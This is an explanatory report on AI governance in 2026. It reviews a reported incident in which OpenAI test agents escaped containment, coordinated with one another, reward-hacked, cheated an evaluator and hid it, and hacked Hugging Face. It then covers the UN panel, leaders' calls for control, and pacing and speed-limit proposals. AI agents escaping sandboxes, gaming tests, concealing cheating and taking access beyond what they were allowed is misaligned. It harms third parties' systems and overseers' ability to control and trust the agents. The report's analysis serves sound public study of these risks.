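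Governments had accepted several individual red lines, mostly before the campaign began. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The EU had already banned some uses of AI, and its 2026 amendments added the ban on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. That ban matches one of the campaign's examples, but child protection has strong support of its own, and nothing shows that the campaign influenced the ban.

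The progress the organisers report consists mainly of meetings. In six months they held six workshops in five countries and spoke to diplomats from more than 20 countries. France, which chaired the G7 in 2026, named AI safety as a priority, and Presidents Trump and Xi discussed guardrails at a summit that year. The organisers also count JD Vance among the leaders who support binding international guardrails, which seems inconsistent with his speech in Paris. They had hoped the Delhi summit would produce the first red lines, but its declaration named no severe risk.

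With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments are very unlikely to meet the campaign's deadline. The nearest thing to progress on a new treaty is on autonomous weapons, another of the campaign's examples. After more than a decade of talks, governments agreed in November to spend two more years on a text that may not be binding.

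## The July 2026 security breach and the warnings at the United Nations

On 21 July 2026, a week before employees of AI companies published their letter on pacing, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two months later, when world leaders met in New York for the UN General Assembly, a scientific panel presented the breach as a warning about loss of control. Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked for tighter control of frontier AI, but the United States rejected any new global system for controlling it.

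### What happened, and when

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them as agents in isolated environments, with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see what they could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents bypassed the restrictions, reached the internet, exchanged messages with agents working on other tasks, and gained access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the activity.

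The agents were mostly searching for answers to their test questions. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages were among those 198. Looking for the answers on other companies' systems is an extreme case of reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grading software would have accepted, but they treated it as insufficient after reading public material about the test. Many kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

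The known damage was small. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached "several credentials" and a limited set of internal data, but that it had found no sign of changes to its public models, Scientific American reported. OpenAI said the breach did not affect its customers' data.

Accounts of the breach give different dates because they cover different events. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. The UN's scientific panel writes of May to July because it includes what the agents did inside OpenAI beforehand. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News story, runs the two together and says that the hack of Hugging Face itself took place between May and July. OpenAI's timeline shows otherwise:

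| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a first message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team starts dealing with an outage the agents have caused; tests later resume |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the breach public |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
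| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible |

OpenAI could have caught the problem sooner. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet, but the people in charge of the July response did not know about the messages or see their significance. OpenAI started the investigation that uncovered what was going on 68 days after the first message.

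### Three conditions for loss of control

The UN's scientific panel, whose first report had come out about two weeks before the breach became public, made the incident the subject of its first short brief. It published the brief on 21 September, as leaders were arriving in New York. In the press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said researchers had long warned that three conditions could lead to loss of control, and that all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel's account of the incident fits them as follows:

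- *A misaligned goal.* OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' ability. The agents instead worked towards passing the test by any available route, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.
- *The capability to pursue the goal.* They got past network restrictions and compromised systems at two companies, and no human directed the individual steps.
- *An environment that allowed it.* Agents in supposedly separate tests could communicate, and the isolation failed. The panel says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices.

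The conditions closely match those in February's *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also led, but the two documents define loss of control differently. The safety report counts only cases where regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly, and OpenAI did regain control in July. The panel's broader definition does not have that requirement. The panel treats the incident as a warning about one route to loss of control, not as an example of the worst outcome.

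*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control in its summary. The panel adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. It makes no recommendations, but reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage their dangers, for example by reporting incidents and using several layers of safeguards.

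The press release makes a stronger claim, that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" because future agents may understand their safeguards and plan around them. One breach cannot establish this, and if OpenAI overlooked basic precautions, the incident was a poor test of how well traditional safeguards work when people apply them properly. The panel has better support for its narrower claim that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

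The panel also had little independent evidence. It drew on disclosures by the two companies, other research and an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* pointed out beforehand that METR's review would cover specific questions rather than fully investigate the causes. Much of the public information about OpenAI's failure therefore comes from the company itself.

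### From models to agents

The panel thinks AI governance is moving from models to agents. Most existing rules, including the EU's threshold for training compute, apply to models, but a model that is harmless when it answers questions can be dangerous when it has tools, internet access and thousands of copies running.

Global Issues reports that around 1,200 agents in this case exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. When one agent found a way past a restriction, others could use it, so a test of a single agent would have underestimated what they could do together. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials for the group.

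Failures can also cross borders. The panel notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, and suggests that AI safety may increasingly be a matter of collective security, not only corporate governance. Collective security is part of the UN's founding purpose, so a panel the UN created has some interest in describing the problem that way, but the point about how little each company or country sees holds regardless. Hugging Face was attacked by software it had no part in testing, and waited five days after its announcement for OpenAI to say whose software it was.

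### Misaligned agents or a careless company

Some experts thought the panel had blamed the wrong party. Jason Tucker and Virginia Dignum had already criticised the panel's first report. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they and a third colleague argue that the system "did exactly what it was built to do" (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026). In their view, OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They see an ordinary failure of secure design and oversight, and think the panel made it look like a technical mystery.

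Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's language. The panel says in a note that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand and do not imply a humanlike mind, but it later says that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward" for the sake of the group. They reply that the text a language model produces while working reflects its training data and its input, and that nobody should read intentions into it.

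Others had made similar complaints about press coverage. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, criticised the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for describing the agents as three successive "AI civilisations", and said OpenAI had encouraged such talk. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar would have preferred something closer to an air-crash report, and calls the breach more a systems problem than an alignment problem.

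The critics are right that OpenAI was careless, as the panel acknowledges. But their explanation of the agents' behaviour also describes misalignment, since a standard case of it is a system that pursues a poor stand-in for what its developers want, by means they did not intend. Misalignment led the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they succeeded because security was poor. The researcher Saxe told Scientific American that the incident would look like an "inflection point", but he also thought better planning could have limited it. In his view, models are now capable enough for a failed test to affect other people's systems.

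The breach is also relevant to the philosophical dispute about power-seeking. Thorstad had argued that the usual examples of misbehaviour involve very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions far better. In one case that OpenAI published, an agent generated text calling the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized", and the attack continued. Being able to describe a limit was not enough to make the system respect it. However, OpenAI had told these agents to hack software and had relaxed their safeguards, so the case is weaker evidence about agents with ordinary tasks, such as booking flights. It is also no evidence that the agents would have tried to disempower humanity.

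The most practical disagreement is over remedies. Tucker and colleagues want companies to be liable for the harm they cause, which would not depend on accepting disputed claims about catastrophe. They say the panel discusses liability but stresses its difficulties, such as proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm. These difficulties are small for the July breach, because OpenAI has admitted what happened and the victim is easy to identify. They are much greater for the disasters the panel worries about, since a bankrupt company could not compensate the victims.

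The panel's independence came into question again four days after the brief. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel's press release was critical of OpenAI, which one might not expect given such ties, but critics could answer that blaming the technology suits the companies better than blaming their management.

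### The Call for Control

On the day of the brief, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched a joint appeal by political leaders, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It refers to the breach without naming either company, saying that capable AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". The next sentence says that leading scientists and executives are warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. The signatories then make three requests:

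1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution. It could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

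The first request, that companies test models before release, does not address the breach well, because these agents did their damage during tests and the main model was never going to be released. Calling the tests mandatory is also odd, because the signatories ask companies to arrange them without promising a law that would require them. The second request is much more relevant, because a duty to share reports might have alerted outsiders to the events of May before July. The third is the most ambitious, but a government could "explore" an institution for years without creating one.

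Counts of the signatories vary. The text of 21 September carries 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. Most are heads of state or government, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The appeal remained open to others. On 22 September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission. In a statement two days later, campaigners said that 22 countries adopted it on the first day, probably confusing the number of leaders with the number of countries.

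Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed. The absence of the United States and China matters most, because their companies build nearly all frontier models. Of the signatories, the Commission has the most direct power over these companies, because it can fine developers and restrict their models in the EU. The other signatories would have to persuade Washington and Beijing, or use their combined market power.

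### The General Assembly and the Security Council

In his farewell address to the General Assembly on 22 September, António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI and warned against killer robots, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement from the Future of Life Institute. In 2023 he had asked for a new UN body. The phrase "responsible pacing" resembles language in the employees' letter of July, but OpenAI also wrote about pacing in August, so he could have taken it from either or from general discussion.

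The phrase "killer robots" drew the same complaint about language that the panel had received. The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury thought it "evokes a science-fiction villain". She wanted the public to ask who had authorised a machine to attack, under what limits, and who would answer for the result. Kentaro Toyama, a professor at the University of Michigan, said such weapons were real, and that a Russian drone had apparently chosen a target by itself in August and killed three Ukrainians (AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)).

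President Trump spoke on the same day as Guterres. He praised AI as "superintelligence" and said the United States would reject efforts to control it while competing with China.

France convened a Security Council meeting on AI the next day. A co-founder of Anthropic had spoken for the industry at the Council's first meeting on the subject, in July 2023. This time, chief executives of AI firms spoke, according to the Associated Press report *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). Dario Amodei said that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly. Sam Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Both asked governments to set safeguards against AI becoming too powerful to control and to ensure that no single company or country held all of its power.

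Amodei made more specific requests. He asked countries to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, work out how to verify what models can do, and set common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, joined by video. Aguirre summarises the three executives' common position as cooperation between countries, shared testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. According to another Future of Life Institute statement, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive* (Brakel, 2026), Amodei and Altman also proposed that inspectors test their systems on site. Inspections would expose the companies to more risk than the extinction statement did, because inspectors could find problems.

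| Speaker | Response at the Council |
|---|---|
| Ed Miliband, British foreign secretary | "We cannot ignore them because they are right"; Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027 |
| Jean-Noël Barrot, French foreign minister | Compared AI to the dawn of the atomic age and said "the international community must now regulate AI" |
| Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser | Worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure" |
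| Fu Cong, Chinese ambassador | Countries should choose their own AI technology and promote open-source models; warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" |

Britain and France did not sign the Call, but they sounded at least as worried as the leaders who did, so they probably did not disagree about the danger. Both had diplomatic projects of their own. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he hoped to broker a global AI agreement through the G20.

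The United States was less opposed to oversight than it sounded. Since June, US officials had been examining new models before release and had forced one company to withdraw two of them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington and Beijing had discussed a possible "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that affect national security. Kratsios objected to other countries having a say in how American companies develop AI. That objection was enough to block the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

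China's emphasis had changed since 2023, when its ambassador told the Council that humanity must be able to press a pause button. Fu was now mainly concerned about access to technology and American dominance. This shift makes it harder to blame Washington alone for the lack of an agreement. China had not signed the Call either, and open-source models, which anyone can copy and run, are harder to recall or slow down than models kept on a company's own servers.

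### What campaigners asked for instead

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' words on 24 September but said the situation required "practical solutions". He wanted every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, to hold companies liable for harm and executives criminally liable for significant harm, and to exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements. He also wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement".

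Licensing before development would have covered OpenAI's unreleased research model, which the Call's pre-release testing would have missed. The breach is weaker evidence for halting recursive self-improvement. The agents were attacking software, not designing better AI, so a halt would not have prevented it. Aguirre must also argue that companies that overlook basic precautions now will overlook more of them when AI does the research and the pace of development increases. That prediction is plausible, but the breach is only one example of how the companies behave.

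On 28 September Mark Brakel, the institute's policy director, made a softer demand. He wanted countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers knew how to make it safe, as the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged two weeks earlier. In the meantime, he wanted governments to invest in hardware that could verify compliance with a future deal between the United States and China. He also warned governments not to shield companies from liability in return for the companies accepting inspectors.

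Rishi Sunak said in 2023 that AI companies should not mark their own homework, and governments agreed at Bletchley to build up their own understanding of the risks. Brakel was therefore wrong to describe the Call as the first time heads of state had recognised that companies could not manage AI's risks alone.

### Whether the breach or the warnings moved the leaders

The breach explains the timing of the Call better than the older warnings do. In February 2026 the EU and 87 countries signed the Delhi declaration, which named no severe risk, although the warnings of 2023 were already well known. Seven months later Ursula von der Leyen signed the Call, which discusses AI systems that break into other systems. The breach was not the only new event, since Mythos had also alarmed governments about cyberattacks, but it is the one the Call describes.

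The organisers' own explanation does not mention the breach. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a Finnish press release from the office of the President of the Republic of Finland, says that researchers, experts and the heads of the largest American AI companies had given warnings in recent weeks, and that Guterres counts uncontrolled AI among three existential risks to humanity, along with the climate and inequality. But these warnings resulted partly from the breach. In August OpenAI had called it a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and a company's warning is more persuasive when it has just lost control of its own agents than when it is making a forecast.

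The older warnings had more influence on what the leaders thought the breach meant and what they asked for. Most of the Call's ideas had been in circulation for years:

| Idea in the Call | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| AI must remain under human control | The Bletchley Declaration's "unintended issues of control", November 2023 |
| Independent evaluators need sufficient access | Full access for outside auditors, in the programme by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, October 2023 |
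| Governments should share reports of serious incidents | National authorities that respond to incidents and cooperate, in the scientists' Venice statement, September 2024 |
| An institution should convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds | An international body that sets tripwires, also in the Venice statement |
| Development could outpace the management of risks | The employees' letter, July 2026 |

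The similarities show that the leaders had a ready-made interpretation and a list of remedies within two months of an unfamiliar event. Norwegian or Finnish officials did not necessarily copy these texts, since such ideas were widespread by 2026.

People who had long worried about loss of control reached that interpretation even faster. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, called the breach a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success in unintended ways. The Institute for Security and Technology matched the breach to its existing list of warning signs. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, and its *'Warning shots' for AI* said that events were bearing out arguments "that were once theoretical".

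The warnings predicted some details of the breach that an ordinary security expert would not have. This is a fairer test than whether the breach seems to fit the warnings, because someone who has expected a danger for ten years may see it in almost any accident. The February safety report said that models exploit loopholes in tests, and on 1 July, before anyone outside had heard of the breach, the UN panel wrote that there were "no scientific guarantees" that agents would follow instructions (Rudaw). An ordinary security expert could have predicted the rest, since weak isolation and missed alerts have caused breaches for decades.

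How people interpreted the breach affected the remedies they proposed. Officials first treated it as a possible crime, and the FBI became involved. A leader who saw it mainly as one company's negligence towards another would probably have asked who should pay and whether the law made that clear. The Call asks for testing, standards, thresholds and perhaps an institution, but does not mention liability.

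## What governments and companies did next, September to December 2026

On the weekend of 12 September 2026, about a week before leaders gathered at the UN, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down. By early December, Anthropic had delayed a training run, the White House had agreed safety commitments with six companies, and nine governments had signed a declaration in Paris. Nearly all of these steps were voluntary. Courts, investigators and legislators were still working on the measures that could force companies to act.

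### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

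He still thought the 2023 proposal to pause had made little sense. The models of that time could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. With current models, he argued, researchers could use an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, not necessarily in this order:

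1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

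Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded favourably. Their support committed them to little, because only the first step called for a company to act on its own. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse but doubted that the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

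### The White House Accord

On 14 September, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported, and at the UN on 22 September he rejected efforts to control the technology. But on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

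Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (webindia123, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*, 2026). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). At the event, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Trump also signed an order that day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The accord therefore covers AI in general, and its name does not mean that the signatories expect machines far beyond human ability.

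On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to follow this up. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, so security agencies kept the leading role in AI policy they had held since the spring. The group had adopted its charter by the middle of the month (Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

The accord contained four commitments but no dates. The task force met the companies in early December and agreed some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

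- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, since the audit itself has no deadline. The January standards are also internal, so six companies could each set a different minimum. The dates still improve on the accord itself, because outsiders will be able to see whether the companies have hired auditors.

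Outsiders know much less about the government's own reviews. On 9 September, a group of advocacy organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework officials use to examine frontier models before release. The letter is on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

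### Trump's changing tone and the hotline with China

By November Trump sounded less dismissive. Early that month he told reporters that he didn't "mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

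His tone changed more than his policy did. He could have signed a voluntary accord whether he believed the danger was a hoax or manageable, so neither the September statement nor the November ones can explain why he signed it. The companies' requests, the breach and the midterm elections may each have contributed, but the public statements do not show which mattered most.

The talks with China had a modest result. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack. But people can only report incidents they have noticed, and OpenAI was slow to understand what its own agents were doing. A hotline also doesn't slow AI development in either country,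 which was the purpose of Amodei's third step.

### The Paris declaration

On 9 November President Macron brought governments, companies and researchers together in Paris. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments among the first signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and four civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

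Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer lists the company Sakana AI. It also adds "verification" to the Canadian version's call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management.

Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris text, though they had not signed the Call for Control in September. The United States and China signed neither. Of the six companies in the White House Accord, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris text.

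The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the findings that are not sensitive in a standard format. They named loss of control among the risks, alongside cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. Three other passages go further than the Call for Control:

- Developers will build ways to shut down the models they control, "including during training and internal use". This would cover unreleased models like the one behind the July breach.
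- Policymakers recognise that laws should make clear who answers for large-scale damage, including when the harm crosses borders.
- Policymakers will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers who raise concerns about systemic risks.

Elsewhere the language is weak. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate", and the signatories will explore whether a mechanism for sharing incident reports would help. They commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this requires little of them in countries without such standards. CeSIA, the French group that helped launch the call for red lines, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). Britain still plans to take the subject to the G20 in 2027 (Libnanews, *Sécurité internationale de l’IA*, 2026), so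 the next test of the text may be whether the US government accepts any of it there.

### Growth in Dublin, enforcement in Brussels

EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November, four days after the Paris meeting. Xinhua's report, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness*, is mostly about money. Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, and needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty. She had signed the Call for Control less than two months earlier. The two positions are compatible, since a government with its own computing centres can do more to study and test AI, but judging by the sums, the leaders seem to have found technological sovereignty more pressing than control.

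The Commission's officials were preparing to use the powers they had gained in August. On 4 December, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that they planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

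The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. The Commission can answer that developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks that arise during a model's development. But if the lawyers are right, the EU can fine a company for what its public models do but not for a breach like the one in July.

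### Amodei's outline of a law

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with five principles for American legislation. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes much of the detail.

1. *Risk assessment.* A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or organisations they license, carry out mandatory tests.
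3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company gives outsiders the access that Anthropic offered in September.
4. *A speed limit.* After training a significantly more capable model, a company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. *Pacing the frontier.* Models that reach certain levels of capability could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

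Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training as well as public releases. He also wants a defined procedure that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In June, officials had made Anthropic withdraw two models without such a procedure.

The fourth principle is the newest. Amodei wants to stop "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without people intervening or understanding the process. He said AI could not yet do this but might be able to in the near future. A waiting period leaves time to study each model before it starts changing the next. Amodei does not object to using AI to write code and filter data, which companies have done for years.

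Amodei still opposed stopping or pausing AI development, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the 60-day wait it had proposed. As an experiment, it will wait that long before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, links the shorter wait to pressure from investors. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares had since fallen below their initial price for a time.

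Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Amodei said it would last longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by then. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

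This is the clearest case so far of a leading developer slowing part of its work and giving safety as the reason. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The delay is still voluntary, and no one outside the company can extend it.

### How much time the measures buy

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress with a mathematical model of how quickly AI speeds up AI research. The group estimated the effect of each measure by adding it to the model and comparing the predicted dates of certain AI milestones with and without it. The model produces a wide range of possible dates, so the group reports medians.

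In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately used the same group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
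| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The six-week delay has so little effect because it holds back one large training run while other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to each new model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of models before the critical point. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, but Gould and Bostock found only 37. They explain that researchers keep working during a wait, using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

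These figures depend on a model in which AI rapidly automates its own development, so anyone who expects slower progress has little reason to put much weight on the difference between 37 days and 84. The figures for the longer wait are also generous, since Lifland assumes the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even with those assumptions, none of the measures comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

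The estimate of two or three days shows that the pretraining delay was hardly a slowdown, but it doesn't measure everything the delay achieved. Anthropic said it wanted time to improve its safeguards, and 18,000 fixes are worth having whether or not the delay postpones dangerous capabilities.

### OpenAI's limits and the trouble with perplexity

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company could go beyond a limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

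Such limits need a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the words that did come next:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gave the words of a three-word passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the formula gives a perplexity of 4. The model's average uncertainty equaled that of a choice among four equally likely words. A model that gave every word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, so a lower score is better.

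Perplexity is an appealing measure because developers already track it, since lowering it is the direct goal of pretraining. It also avoids some weaknesses of training compute, because a better algorithm lowers a model's perplexity even if the company uses no more computation.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards.

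The last objection is the most serious. After pretraining, a company can use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at writing software or running experiments without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving the abilities that matter most for recursive self-improvement. It would also be relying more on reinforcement learning, which can encourage reward hacking. Regulators could combine perplexity with capability tests, though those tests also have weaknesses.

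OpenAI's proposal and Amodei's fifth principle both let a company proceed once it has shown that its safeguards are adequate. This resembles the safety case that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues recommended in 2023. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to approve, and companies could continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". The AI Futures Project would rather cap the share of computing power that companies use for AI research, which an inspector could check without deciding whether a model is safe.

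### Self-serving or far too weak

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to restrain it. The charge is plausible, since costly audits would burden new competitors most.

However, other parts of the plan are strange choices for a company seeking comfortable rules, which would normally ask for a single national standard and protection from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei saying that states should be free in most areas to pass stricter laws than a federal one, and that obeying the law should not shield companies from liability. Amodei also asked for officials to have the power to block training, which they could use against Anthropic first because it has one of the most capable models.

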